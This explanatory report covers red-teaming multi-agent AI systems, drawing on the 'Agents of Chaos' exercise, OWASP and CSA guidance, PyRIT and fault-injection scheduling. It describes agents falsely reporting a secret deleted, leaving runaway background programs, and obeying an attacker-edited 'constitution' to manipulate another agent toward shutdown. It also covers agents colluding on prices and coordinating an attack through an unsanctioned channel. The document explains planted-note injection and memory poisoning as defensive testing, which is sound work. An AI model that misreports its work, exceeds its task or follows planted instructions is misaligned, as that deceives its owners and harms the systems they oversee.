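Attackers in a live exercise have to find their own way to do harm, whereas in a controlled experiment researchers decide what access the attacker starts with. The agents in a live exercise also keep their memories and accounts from one day to the next. *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), by Natalie Shapira of Northeastern University and 37 colleagues, describes a live exercise in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents.

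### Six agents on two chat servers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools, messaging channels and a scheduler. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another server. Each agent had an email account and its own virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer. The agents could run commands freely on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions.

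Every agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. The testers were volunteers from the lab and its collaborators, and most attacks came from people who did not own the agent they attacked. Some requests were harmless, but some testers had a harmful goal and changed tactics when an attempt failed, which makes this a red-team exercise.

*Agents of Chaos* presents eleven main cases and five more in which the agents mostly held firm. Its website lists ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour because it classes one of the main cases, in which one agent taught another a skill, as a success. The table covers the cases that have less to do with shared resources.

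| Case | Agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | Disabled its own email program to protect a non-owner's secret, then wrongly reported that the secret was gone |
| 2 | Ash, Doug, Mira | Ran commands or handed over email records for people who did not own them |
| 3 | Jarvis | Disclosed its owner's bank details after an indirect request |
| 6 | Quinn | Could not finish answers on politically sensitive topics because the model's provider cut them off |
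| 7 | Ash | Deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server after a researcher made it apologise repeatedly for a privacy violation |
| 8 | Ash | Accepted an impostor as its owner and overwrote its own files |
| 11 | Ash | Emailed a false accusation to its whole mailing list at an impostor's request |
| 12 | Ash | Refused to pass harmful instructions to other agents, despite more than a dozen variations |
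| 13 | Ash | Refused to forge the sender's address on an email |
| 14 | Jarvis | Refused to alter stored emails directly, although it shared storage with the email server |
| 15 | Doug, Mira | Refused to obey an impostor who claimed to be their owner |

### Loops and an overloaded mail server

In the fourth case, two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, so their owner shut one down. The owner then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Afterward, the researchers tried four ways to create a real loop.

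A researcher first asked the agent Ash to watch its own files until they stopped changing, and Ash finished after about three minutes. The second task had no natural end. Ash handed it to two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such tasks, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and contention over files, but left both programs running.

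In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own messages in the shared channel for those of a second copy of itself. It posted its source code so that the two could compare, and took about six minutes to sort out the mistake. In the fourth, a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep responding to each other. They did so for about an hour, designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and then cancelled the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. The researchers first reported that this conversation lasted at least nine days, then corrected the figure in a later version.

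The background programs are more worrying than the conversation because they keep using the machine after everyone has stopped paying attention. In this exercise, an agent could waste only its own machine's processor time, but on the shop's single cluster the same programs would take capacity from the checkout. A tester could find the problem without attacking anything, by making a few open-ended requests and checking an hour later what was still running. Patil's phases don't include this test because they disturb an agent's tools, information and neighbours but not the requests it receives.

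In the fifth case, a researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her. Each started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent a series of emails with large attachments, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. Neither agent told its owner about the growing files, although he was measuring the server's storage as part of the test.

The attachments totaled only about 100 megabytes, and each agent had 20 gigabytes of storage, so something other than disk space probably ran out. The researchers don't say what it was. The case shows that a stranger could stop the service, but it doesn't show which limit the owner should have raised or monitored. An ordinary load test would probably have found the same weakness, and by controlling the load, engineers could also have identified the limit.

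### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

The tenth case is much stronger evidence for using an attacker. A researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. The text was on an outside website where the researcher could edit it, and Ash kept a link to it in its memory file. The researcher later added special days on which Ash had to behave in particular ways, including one on which it was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

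Ash refused about half the time when the researcher told it to read the document and act on it. After a refusal, the researcher reworded the instructions, sometimes using the reasons Ash had just given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Ash sent Flux manipulative emails to try to make Flux shut down. It also removed several people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

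A tester who used fault injection instead, putting one fixed version of the document in Ash's memory, would have had roughly an even chance of seeing a refusal and might have concluded that Ash was safe. The attacker did better by learning from the refusals. The researchers don't say how many rewordings each attack needed, so a company cannot use the case to estimate how long its own testers should keep trying.

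The document was also harmless when Ash first accepted it, so a check at that moment would have found nothing wrong. The attacker changed the text afterwards, without editing Ash's memory file.

Ash then gave the link to Jarvis without being asked. Both agents could now read a text that had influenced one of them, although nobody had set it up as a shared resource. An inventory the owners drew up on the first day would not have included it. The same could happen at the shop if its deployment agent followed a release checklist on somebody else's website and recommended it to the cost-cutting agent.

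### Advice and warnings between agents

Agents can also pass each other useful knowledge. In the ninth case, a person asked Doug to teach Mira how to download research papers, which Doug had learned to do with human help. Doug's first instructions failed because the two machines had different software and the website blocked Mira's request. Mira noticed the file it had received was suspiciously small and asked for alternatives, one of which worked.

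Mira checked whether Doug's advice worked, not whether its owner would have approved of it. A shortcut around a security control would pass the same check. The researchers make a similar point about the constitution, which Ash shared with Jarvis in the same kind of friendly exchange.

In the sixteenth case, sharing information helped the agents defend themselves. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their work in a common channel. Doug noticed that the researcher had made the same request to both of them, which neither agent could have seen from its own conversations. Doug warned Mira, which promised to refuse such requests in future.

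The researchers found no lasting record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have kept it in later sessions. A red team that ended the test when Mira made the promise would have recorded an improvement that might not have lasted until the next day. To check whether it lasted, the testers would have to repeat the request a day or two later.

In the fifteenth case, two agents, Doug and Mira, trusted each other's judgement too readily. An impostor emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that a thief had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both disbelieved the email and asked for confirmation through that same Discord account. Each then treated the other's agreement as further evidence. They were right, but if a thief had controlled the account, both would have been wrong for the same reason, which is the problem with voting among similar agents.

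In the eighth case, the failure came from sharing too little information between channels. The agent Ash recognised an impostor in a channel where it had already become suspicious of that person. When the impostor opened a new private channel, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the false identity. Testers therefore need to check whether agents miss warnings, as well as whether they receive harmful text.

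### The limits of an existence proof

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often the attack would work. *Agents of Chaos* sets out only to prove that such weaknesses exist and does not estimate failure rates. The researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one found a way, so even a simple success rate for that attack is unavailable.

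An exercise with more testers is also more likely to uncover a given weakness. Suppose each tester has a 5% chance of finding it and they work independently. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 64% with twenty testers and 10% with two. A clean report from two people hired for a fortnight would therefore be weak evidence that a company's agents are safe.

The agents were unusually exposed because the researchers deliberately gave untrusted people direct access to the agents' channels, which OpenClaw's developers advise against. According to documentation quoted by Futurism, the software does not provide a security boundary between hostile users of the same agent. The project's website also describes the agents as having a mandate to help any researcher who asked. This mandate makes some of their obedience to non-owners less surprising, but it hardly excuses disclosing an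 owner's bank details.

The results still have practical value because many people run agents carelessly. According to Futurism, the security company Gen Threat Labs found more than 18,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to attacks from the internet. Some of the attacks should fail at the first step against a company that follows the security advice.

The exercise also differs from the systems in the last row of Patil's matrix. No lead agent or central program divided a common job among the six agents, so this was not multi-agent orchestration. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their scheduler unless someone told them to. Each agent had its own machine and storage. The agents mainly shared chat channels and email, and had no joint write access to a database or cluster. The study is good evidence about what an attacker can do through shared channels, but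 almost none about agents competing for shared state or capacity.

A fairer test of Patil's extra requirement would have included staged fault injection on the same agents. Without that comparison, the researchers cannot say which weaknesses only an attacker would find. The overloaded mail server and the endless background programs look like failures that ordinary testing could expose. Ash's obedience to the edited constitution seems much harder to find unless someone rewrites the text after each refusal.

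The study also does not support a comparison of the two models, because the researchers tested Ash, which used Kimi K2.5, more often than any other agent. Ash appears in nine of the sixteen cases, including the impersonation, the constitution and the false accusation.

### The paper that Patil cites

In her VentureBeat article, Patil supports her third phase with a February 2026 paper by more than 30 researchers at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, without giving its title. According to her, well-aligned agents drifted towards manipulation and false reports of finished work "purely from incentive structures, no adversarial prompting required".

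Patil very probably means *Agents of Chaos*, which appeared on 23 February 2026. Its 38 authors include people from all four universities she names, although the largest group is from Northeastern, which she doesn't mention. A day later, Constellation Research's *Agents of Chaos paper raises agentic AI questions* (2026) listed the same four universities first, in the same order as Patil. The paper also matches her mention of false reports of finished work. The identification is an inference from these details, but another paper is very unlikely to match them all.

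If this is the study Patil meant, Patil misdescribes it. The researchers openly invited people to attack the agents, and they did not set up competing rewards to see whether incentives alone would corrupt the agents. Some failures happened without an attack. One agent kept answering the same emails because nobody had told it when to stop, and Ash published the names of six researchers without their consent. The study does not trace these mistakes to incentives.

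The misunderstanding was circulating before Patil's article. Sharma (2026), in *how autonomous AI agents, when placed in competitive or open environments*, reproduces a post from X that attributes the agents' behaviour to incentives and denies that malicious prompts were needed. A March 2026 blog post about *Agents of Chaos* makes the same claim in similar words. Patil may have picked up the idea from a summary like these, but there is no direct evidence of this.

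Other experiments support Patil's general point better. The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes one by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business for a year, trying to maximise its profits. The researchers neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade it, and the agents withheld refunds and colluded on prices. This cannot be the paper Patil cites, because it has only two authors, but it fits her description of the cause more closely. Anthropic's experiment with three agents under incompatible orders also produced sabotage without an attacker.

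Patil's third phase therefore still has a sound basis. The paper she cites for it is better evidence for the adversarial red team, the only part of her matrix for which she offers no evidence.

### Incidents in working systems

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers therefore have to check what agents share rather than assume that the system works as designed.

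It is much harder to find well-documented accidents in which deployed agents conflict over a database, a budget or a set of files. Patil's account of a restarted cluster is anonymous and undated, so it does not count as well documented.

Such collisions may be common but hard to recognise. If the shop's deployment agent restarted the checkout just after the cost-cutting agent had reduced the connection pool, the logs would show two permitted actions followed by an outage. An engineer might reasonably conclude that the pool was too small, enlarge it and close the incident. Even a company that understood the cause would have little reason to publish it. The shortage of public examples is therefore weak evidence that collisions are rare.

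The number of published incidents depends on at least four things:

published incidents = systems in use × collisions per system × share recognised × share published.

If 1,000 companies each had one collision a month, there would be 12,000 a year. If engineers recognised a tenth of them and companies published 1% of those, the public would learn of 12. The public would learn of the same number if only 12 collisions had happened and companies had published them all, so the true number could differ a thousandfold without changing the number of reports.

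Investigating one incident thoroughly does not show how common such incidents are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asked for deeper access to AI companies' data, partly so that investigators could learn how often similar incidents had occurred during training. Companies that run agents could keep comparable records by counting near misses and total operating hours as well as outages.

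After an incident, it is also hard to tell whether an exercise would have prevented it. Once engineers know that two agents collided over a connection pool, they can easily write a test that reproduces the collision, but this doesn't show that anyone would have chosen that test beforehand. To find out, a company could rebuild the system as it was before the incident and give it to two teams that know nothing about what happened, one to inject faults and the other to attack it. A single trial would be weak evidence, because one team might be luckier or more skilled, but a series of trials would begin to show what red teaming adds to fault injection.

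Incident records don't include successful exercises, because when testers find a weakness and engineers repair it, there is no outage to report. The records contain only failures that testing missed, that nobody tested for, or that someone found but didn't repair.

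## What published guidance tells red teams to examine

A company that follows Patil's matrix still has to decide what its red team should examine. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers this in detail. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation for cloud security, produced it with a project of OWASP, a foundation best known for its lists of the worst security risks in web software. Huang (2025), the lead author, writes for experienced security testers and sorts the threats into twelve categories, each with its own tests. He does not explain how to rank the weaknesses or repair them.

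*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a shorter list of ten risks, announced in December 2025. The table puts the guide's categories beside the closest OWASP entries, though the matches are approximate.

| Category in the guide | What the red team tries to do | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization and control hijacking | Command an agent without authority, or keep permissions that should have ended | Identity and privilege abuse |
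| Checker out of the loop | Stop warnings from reaching whoever supervises the agents | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| Critical system interaction | Make an agent send unsafe commands to machinery or other critical systems | Tool misuse |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Change what an agent is trying to achieve | Agent goal hijack |
| Hallucination exploitation | Get an agent to invent something and act on it | None |
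| Impact chain and blast radius | Spread from one compromised agent to others | Cascading failures |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Put false material into training data or reference documents | Memory and context poisoning |
| Memory and context manipulation | Plant false memories, or make an agent forget its limits | Memory and context poisoning |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Forge messages, abuse trust or disrupt coordination | Insecure inter-agent communication |
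| Resource and service exhaustion | Use up computing power, quotas or money | None |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Replace a component the agents rely on with a harmful one | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Untraceability | Act without leaving a usable record | None |

OWASP's other two entries, unexpected code execution and rogue agents, have no category of their own in the guide.

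### The guide's tests for shared resources

For **multi-agent exploitation**, Huang has the team intercept and alter messages, impersonate a trusted agent, and take over one agent to give orders to the rest. One test looks for a "confused deputy", a privileged agent that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Dreadnode's treasury agent acted as a confused deputy when it paid an unknown account because a trusted agent forwarded the request. In another test, two agents supply the same false reading so that each appears to confirm the other. The team also checks whether a worker agent can change the lead agent's plan by putting instructions in its reply.

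Some tests in this category cover contention. The team puts overlapping tasks in the queue, times its actions to cause race conditions, and checks whether the agents recover from a deadlock, in which each waits for the other. At the shop, these tests could expose the race for database connections. The category also includes steps listed under "autonomous agentic red teaming", but these mostly describe training agents to watch network traffic and raise alerts, which is monitoring rather than attack.

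The tests for **resource exhaustion** use resource-heavy requests, many parallel sessions and rapid calls to outside services. They also cover "economic denial of service", in which an attacker runs up the victim's cloud bill. The team checks whether a spending cap or an alert stops the attack. Huang describes most of these tests for a single agent. When agents share capacity, the team also has to monitor the agents it isn't attacking. For example, if the team floods the shop's monitoring agent with complaints, that agent may keep working normally while the checkout slows down.

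In **blast radius** tests, the team starts with control of one agent that has few privileges and tries to reach other agents and systems. It then repeats the exercise from agents with different privileges. Patil leaves open whether the attackers may start inside the system, but in these tests they do. The team also isolates the compromised agent, restores it and checks that the problem doesn't come back. The shop would have trouble with this test because its three agents share a credential. Shutting down the monitoring agent would not stop an intruder who had already copied the credential, and cancelling the credential would stop all three agents from using it.

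To test **memory manipulation**, the team plants false information and returns in a later session to see whether it still influences the agent. It also splits a forbidden operation over several sessions so that none looks suspicious, and floods the agent with material to see whether it loses track of its security rules. Huang puts the test of a store that several agents share under knowledge base poisoning, so a company that chose only the memory category would miss it. In that test, the team changes an entry, follows its effects from agent to agent and tries to restore the earlier version.

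**Permission escalation** is in the first category in the table. The team gives an agent temporary permission for one task, tries to use that permission for another, and checks afterwards that it has ended. The team also runs several tasks in sequence to see whether permissions accumulate. The shop's monitoring agent already has a credential that lets it restart production, so it would not need to escalate its permissions.

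### Insecure messages and cascading failures

OWASP's entry on insecure communication covers messages that agents accept without adequate checks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives forged senders and injected text as the results. In its version of the entry, Palo Alto Networks, a security company, lists encryption, authentication and semantic validation as the missing protections. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, authentication shows who sent it, and semantic validation checks whether its content makes sense.

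A red team has to test attacks on the communication channel separately from planted instructions, because encryption and authentication don't stop a genuine agent from passing on a planted instruction. To test a replay attack, the team records a genuine rollback request and sends it again a week later. The sender's signature is still valid, so the deployment agent needs an expiry time or a one-time number to recognise the copy.

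Aikido, which also sells security software, counts shared memory as a route for messages between agents. By that definition, the shop's notes store falls under both insecure communication and memory poisoning, so the team should check who can write to it and what the agents do with its contents.

Palo Alto Networks says a cascading failure can start with an accidental fault or a malicious event that spreads through connected agents. Testers can look for one without an attacker by breaking a tool. Finding a cascade is therefore an argument for a red team only if fault injection would be unlikely to produce the event that starts it.

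Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist the ten risks are not theoretical, and in their announcement they name a real incident for six of them. They name none for insecure communication or cascading failures, the two entries most specific to multi-agent systems. This fits the general shortage of documented incidents in such systems, and it means the case for these two entries rests more on experiments and expert opinion than on known losses.

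### A checklist by shared resource

The two lists overlap enough to give a red team a question for each kind of shared resource. They cover accidental contention less, so the rows for state and capacity are also based on the experiments without an attacker.

| Shared resource | Question | Evidence to collect | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State (files, databases, memory) | Can a false or conflicting entry lead another agent to do harm? | The store's version history, a log of which agents read the entry, and the state of production before, during and after the run | An agent makes a harmful change because of the entry, or the entry still has effects after engineers delete it |
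| Channels (mailboxes, queues, chat) | Can a forged, altered or repeated message make an agent act? | Each message as sent and as received, the result of any identity check, and the action that followed | An agent carries out a harmful request, or nobody can establish where the request came from |
| Capacity (processors, connections, quotas, money) | Can one agent or an outsider use up what the others need? | Usage figures from the cluster, bills from the provider, and the share of customer requests that succeed | Service falls below an agreed level, or spending passes its cap and nothing stops it |
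| Credentials (passwords, keys, permissions) | Can an agent, or somebody controlling it, do more than its job requires? | The agent's permissions before and after the task, and access logs from the services it used | An action outside the agent's job succeeds, or a temporary permission outlasts its task |

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a false entry in the notes store can lead the deployment agent to act. The test could go as follows:

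1. Engineers make a copy of the system with the same agents, permissions and notes but no real customers. They record the current release and the size of the connection pool.
2. The team submits a complaint containing a planted instruction through the ordinary customer form. In separate runs, it submits a complaint about the same problem without the instruction.
3. The team checks the store's history to see whether the monitoring agent saved the instruction, and the access log to see whether the deployment agent read it.
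4. The team reads the release number from the cluster to find out whether a rollback took place.
5. The team deletes the note and runs the agents again, in case another note contains a copy or summary of it.

The ordinary complaints matter because the deployment agent may sometimes roll back a release for no good reason. If it does so in 7 of 20 runs with the planted instruction and 2 of 20 without it, the instruction probably caused about five of the seven rollbacks. A team that ran only the tests with the instruction would attribute all seven to the attack.

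The company also has to define failure before the first run. It might treat a saved instruction as a weakness to repair and an unwanted rollback as a failed test. Patil's matrix gives no way to classify the planted note that the deployment agent ignores, but under these definitions the team would report it as a weakness. The team should then reword the complaint and try again, so just running the guide's sample prompts would not be a full red-team exercise.

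### Why agents' own reports are not enough

The team reads the release number from the cluster because an agent can be wrong about what it has done. The deployment agent might report a rollback that never happened because the tool timed out. It might also say it refused the request after another agent had already carried it out. In *Agents of Chaos*, a tester who relied on Ash's report would have recorded that a secret had been deleted when it still existed.

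The final state of the system can mislead too. If the deployment agent rolls back the release and restores it ten minutes later, the release number at the end of the run looks normal, although customers may have spent those ten minutes unable to pay. The team therefore needs measurements throughout the run. Theft is even harder to detect, because copying the customer database leaves it unchanged. The team needs access logs and a record of the data that left the system.

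These records are useful only if the agents cannot alter them. Huang tells testers to try to delete or change logs using the agents' own permissions. The shop could keep a second copy of its logs somewhere the deployment credential doesn't give access to. But while the agents share that credential, the logs won't show which agent used it. The engineers could compare the log times with each agent's record of its tool calls, but giving each agent a separate credential would be more reliable.

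Agents' explanations are still worth keeping because they may help an engineer work out why the deployment agent treated a note as true, even though they can't establish what the agent did.

### What PyRIT can and cannot test

Testers can automate part of the work with PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), an open-source Microsoft program for attacking generative AI systems. The user chooses a target and supplies prompts or a goal. PyRIT sends the prompts, records the replies and passes them to a scorer, often another language model, to determine whether the attack worked. In its adaptive modes, an attacking model revises the prompts based on the target's replies.

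The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) compared PyRIT with the requirements of the 2025 guide. PyRIT did well at sending large numbers of prompts, holding adaptive conversations and keeping records, but much worse at the tasks that matter most when agents share resources. The last column applies the ratings to the shop.

| Task | Rating | What PyRIT would miss at the shop |
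|---|---|---|
| Tracking an agent's state | Not supported | Whether the false note is in the store |
| Testing coordination between agents | Not supported | How the note gets from the monitoring agent to the deployment agent |
| Checking for misuse of tools | Partial | Whether an agent that agrees to a rollback actually starts one |
| Analysing behaviour over long runs | Partial | A gradual change in what the agents are willing to do |

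The evaluation also found that PyRIT does not simulate attacks on orchestration, such as one that changes how a lead agent orders its tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance rates support for prompt-level testing at 80% and for whole-system validation at 40%. These percentages look like summary judgements, so the ratings for individual tasks are more useful.

The evaluation lists memory poisoning as a supported test, but its sample prompts only tell the model that it remembers something false, for instance that an administrator told it to delete the system logs. A scorer then judges whether the model refuses. This tests whether a model accepts a false claim about its past. Because the test writes nothing to a memory store, it cannot show whether a second agent would later find the false entry.

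The evaluation's test plan also has too few prompts for its stated aim. The aim is to produce statistically significant data, with a target of fewer than 5% successful attacks, but the plan uses only 20 prompts for each type. Even if the model refused all 20, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 13.9% at 95% confidence, by Carter and Woolson's formula. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 refusals in a row, and the result would apply only to prompts drawn from the same population. The plan includes refusal rates of 90% and 95%, but these appear to be sample output, since it lists running the tests as a next step.

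#### The work left to people

Human testers first have to find out which agents can read or change each resource and decide which harm to pursue. PyRIT cannot discover that the shop's notes store connects a complaint form to a rollback. The Cloud Security Alliance also expects an expert to choose the attacking and scoring models, because many models refuse to write attacks and the quality of the rest varies.

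Testers then have to connect the program to the system's own records. The shop might answer a complaint with only an automatic thank-you message, which doesn't show whether the attacking model's wording worked. An engineer could write a scorer that reads the release number from the copied cluster and sends the result back to PyRIT. The program could then reword complaints overnight without supervision.

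People also need to look at results over a longer period. PyRIT can hold multi-turn conversations but has no built-in way to detect drift in an agent's behaviour. A tester would have to repeat the same requests over several days, compare the agents' actions and decide whether a change came from the planted note, a model update or ordinary variation.

Not every automated tool shares these limitations of PyRIT. Dreadnode's ATLAS already attacks messages between agents and mostly scores what agents do, so a company that uses it would have less to build. The company would still have to decide what counts as harm in its own business.

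### How much weight the guidance carries

The lists record what experienced people consider dangerous. OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners helped develop its Top 10. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report thousands of comments and a review board that included a NIST specialist. Such a broad review makes the list less likely to omit a threat that specialists already know well, though the NIST specialist's participation does not make it a NIST standard.

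An OWASP project helped produce the Cloud Security Alliance's guide, so the two documents may share assumptions, and their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be. The experiments described earlier are more independent evidence for several entries, particularly false messages and planted memories.

Huang describes certain tests as emerging practices rather than established standards, and leaves the measurement of results outside the guide's scope. But he suggests some measures that testers might agree on, including the share of attacks that succeed, the time needed to contain them and the number of harmful actions that nobody detects. These all describe performance during a test, so a company could improve every one of them and still not know whether it had prevented any harm in production.

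A company could at least check whether the guide helps testers find weaknesses. It might put ten known flaws into a copy of its system, such as a permission that never expires and a queue that accepts repeated messages. It would then give identical copies to two equally skilled teams, only one of which uses the guide. If the team with the guide found eight flaws and the other found five, the company would have modest evidence that the guide helps, provided whoever planted the flaws had not taken them from the guide.

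## How the red-team exercise fits with staged fault injection

Patil puts red teams in two different places. The testing pipeline in her May VentureBeat article has a security red team and load testing in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out a release. The four phases of chaos testing come later, in pre-production. Her matrix instead adds an adversarial red team to the four phases, which most readers would take to mean after them. A company could also run the red team after every phase. The order matters because a repair prompted by one method can make the other method's results out of date.

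### Three possible orders

The best reason to start with the red team is that attackers often find design flaws, which take more work to fix later. At the shop, they would soon notice that the monitoring agent holds a credential that can restart production. Giving each agent its own credential changes what all three can do, so the shop would have to repeat any fault injection it had already done.

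A red team that goes first also wastes time on weaknesses that a simple program could find, such as the mail server in *Agents of Chaos* that stopped after ten emails, and it can't test repairs made after it finishes. Suppose fault injection later shows that the deployment agent hangs when the notes store is slow, and engineers give it a backup copy to read. Anyone who can write to the backup now has a new way to mislead the agent, and the red team finished too early to test for it.

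If the red team goes last, it attacks the system that customers will use. By then the engineers know how the agents behave under ordinary faults, so they can tell whether an unwanted rollback during an attack is unusual. The red team can also use the fault-injection results to pick targets, which saves some of the weeks that a real intruder might spend studying the system.

The drawback is that a design flaw may be found just before launch, when fixing it means repeating the phases and missing the launch date. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that a red team's purpose conflicts with the developers' deadlines. They recommend making the red team independent of the developers or rewarding it for genuine stress testing.

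Attacking after every phase makes causes easier to trace, because each attack covers only what the phase has just added. But the first phase involves a single agent, so an attack there reveals little about sharing. Repeating the exercise also adds preparation time. If each exercise needs three days of preparation, four need 12.

A rough calculation can help a company decide whether to run the red team before or after the four phases. Suppose the red team takes 10 working days and the phases take 12. If there is a 60% chance that the phases will force changes that make the red team's results out of date, running the red team first wastes an average of 6 days. If there is a 40% chance that the red team will force changes that make the phases' results out of date, running it last wastes an average of 4.8 days. With a flaw as obvious as the shop's shared credential, that 40% might be 90%, and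 running the red team last would waste 10.8 days. These figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that a company should run the red team early if it doubts the design.

The red teaming could be spread out, with a short attack on the design before the first phase, automated attacks during the phases, and the main exercise at the end. That would also explain Patil's two placements, although she does not say she had this in mind.

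### An attack during a fault

A company that runs the red-team exercise and staged fault injection only at separate times does not test an attack on a system that already has faults. Iannillo (2025) notes in *ChaosLLM* that existing robustness tests for agents focus on attacks through prompts and overlook ordinary faults, such as tools that crash or time out.

Suppose the shop's deployment agent checks every note about a bad release against the monitoring feed, a live stream of error rates and response times. The red team plants a false note that the current release is failing. The feed shows normal error rates, so the agent ignores the note. In a separate test, engineers degrade the feed until half the readings are missing, and the agent leaves the release alone. The agent has passed both tests. But if it reads the false note while the feed is degraded, it has a reason to roll back the release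 and no reliable way to check whether the note is true.

To measure the effect, the testers need to run four conditions the same number of times. The table shows invented counts of unwanted rollbacks in 40 runs.

| | Feed working | Feed degraded |
|---|---|---|
| No false note | 0 | 2 |
| False note | 2 | 18 |

The fault and the note each cause a rollback in 5% of runs when tested alone. If they acted independently, the two together would cause rollbacks in 9.75% of runs (1 − 0.95²), or about 4 out of 40. The other 14 rollbacks happen because the fault removes the check that usually stops the attack. A team that ran only the separate tests would have seen two rollbacks in each and might have accepted the risk.

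An attacker doesn't need much luck for an attack to coincide with a fault. Suppose the feed has an independent 1% chance of being degraded in any given hour. A message that the agent reads only once then has a 1% chance of arriving while the feed is degraded. But a note in the shared store stays there until somebody deletes it, and if the agent rereads it every hour for a week, there is about an 82% chance that it will read the note at least once during a fault. The attacker might also cause the fault by flooding the website until the feed falls behind.

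Testing every combination of twelve faults and ten attacks would take 4,800 runs, with 40 runs for each of the 120 pairs. Testers can reduce that number by applying the reasoning behind lineage-driven fault injection. After each failed attack, they work out what stopped it, disable that, and attack again. Here the feed stopped the false note, so they degrade the feed. If a human approver had stopped it, they would test what happens when the approver is slow to reply.

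#### Faults and attacks in one schedule

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes a way to organise such tests. The framework records every message, tool call and change to memory, then checks the record against contracts, which are rules that a program can verify. For example, a contract may require an agent to verify its information shortly before any action that affects the outside world. When a run breaks a contract, the program identifies the first step that did so.

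The testers compare normal runs, runs with injected faults, and runs in which a program searches for small disturbances that break a contract. The program can schedule a disturbance for each step of a run. Because its library includes both slow services and untrusted notes in shared memory, one schedule could degrade the shop's feed at step 3 and plant the note at step 5. Each disturbance gets a score based on how much text it changes, how many fault points it uses and how severe it is. A limit on the total score keeps the disturbances plausible, and raising the limit lets testers see how quickly performance falls with more disruption.

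Paduraru and colleagues use "adversarial" to mean choosing the worst disturbances from a fixed library, which doesn't necessarily involve a malicious person. The search can therefore miss a misleading note that nobody thought to add to the library, unless an attacking model or a human tester writes new notes.

Their rule for containing faults also needs care when an attacker is present. After a fault, the system must notice it within a set number of steps, respond within another set number, and still satisfy its contracts at the end. Switching to another service counts as a response, so the deployment agent could notice that the feed has failed and rely on the notes store instead, as the attacker wants. Only a suitable contract, such as a ban on unverified rollbacks, would catch the mistake.

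Paduraru and colleagues have not yet published any test results, so the framework is a detailed design whose value in practice is unknown.

### Where to run the tests

Patil's phases become harder by adding more faults, but all four take place in pre-production. Reid and colleagues instead recommend making the setting more realistic in four stages:

1. Simulations use simplified tasks to give early clues about how the agents interact.
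2. Sandbox tests add realistic constraints but keep the system isolated.
3. A pilot uses the agents for real work on a small scale, with extra controls and closer human oversight.
4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for both known and unknown failures.

Results from each stage should agree with the earlier ones, and the team should investigate any discrepancy before moving on. For example, if the deployment agent asks for help whenever the feed fails in the sandbox but acts alone in the pilot, the shop should find out why before expanding the pilot.

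The two kinds of staging are compatible, since the shop could run all of Patil's phases in a sandbox and repeat a few of the safer tests in a pilot. Reid and colleagues warn that a pilot may hide coordination problems, because people supervise the agents more closely than they will later. A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence of how the agents will behave with less supervision.

Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor when the simulation is less trustworthy. For example, a simulated failure rate of 2% and a factor of three would mean planning for 6%. This method suits accidents better than attacks, because attackers can choose the worst conditions.

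Their version of red teaming includes hostile agents and degraded conditions, such as unreliable tools and scarce resources. So it covers much of what Patil calls fault injection, but they do not describe a test that combines an attack with a fault. Their report deals mainly with unreliable agents inside one organisation, and less with deliberate deception. It is more useful for deciding how to stage the tests than for planning attacks.

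AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* compares a shared staging environment with one reserved for chaos testing. Shared staging catches regressions (changes that break something that used to work) faster, while a dedicated environment limits the damage during exploratory tests.

A red team's work is exploratory, so it is better suited to a dedicated environment than to shared staging. Once the team finds an attack that works, engineers can save it as a fixed test and run it in shared staging before every release to check whether the old weakness has returned. The saved test doesn't adapt, so it cannot replace the next red-team exercise.

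AWS recommends blocking a release if the agents have become worse at handling failures. Its guidance covers three types of failure, which are broken components, poor coordination between agents, and business disruptions. Business disruptions, such as a delayed approval or a change in the format of incoming data, may not trigger any technical alarm. None of the three types includes attackers, but a red team could use the same disruptions. For example, it might send a false rollback request while the only person who can approve rollbacks is on holiday, then see whether the agents wait.

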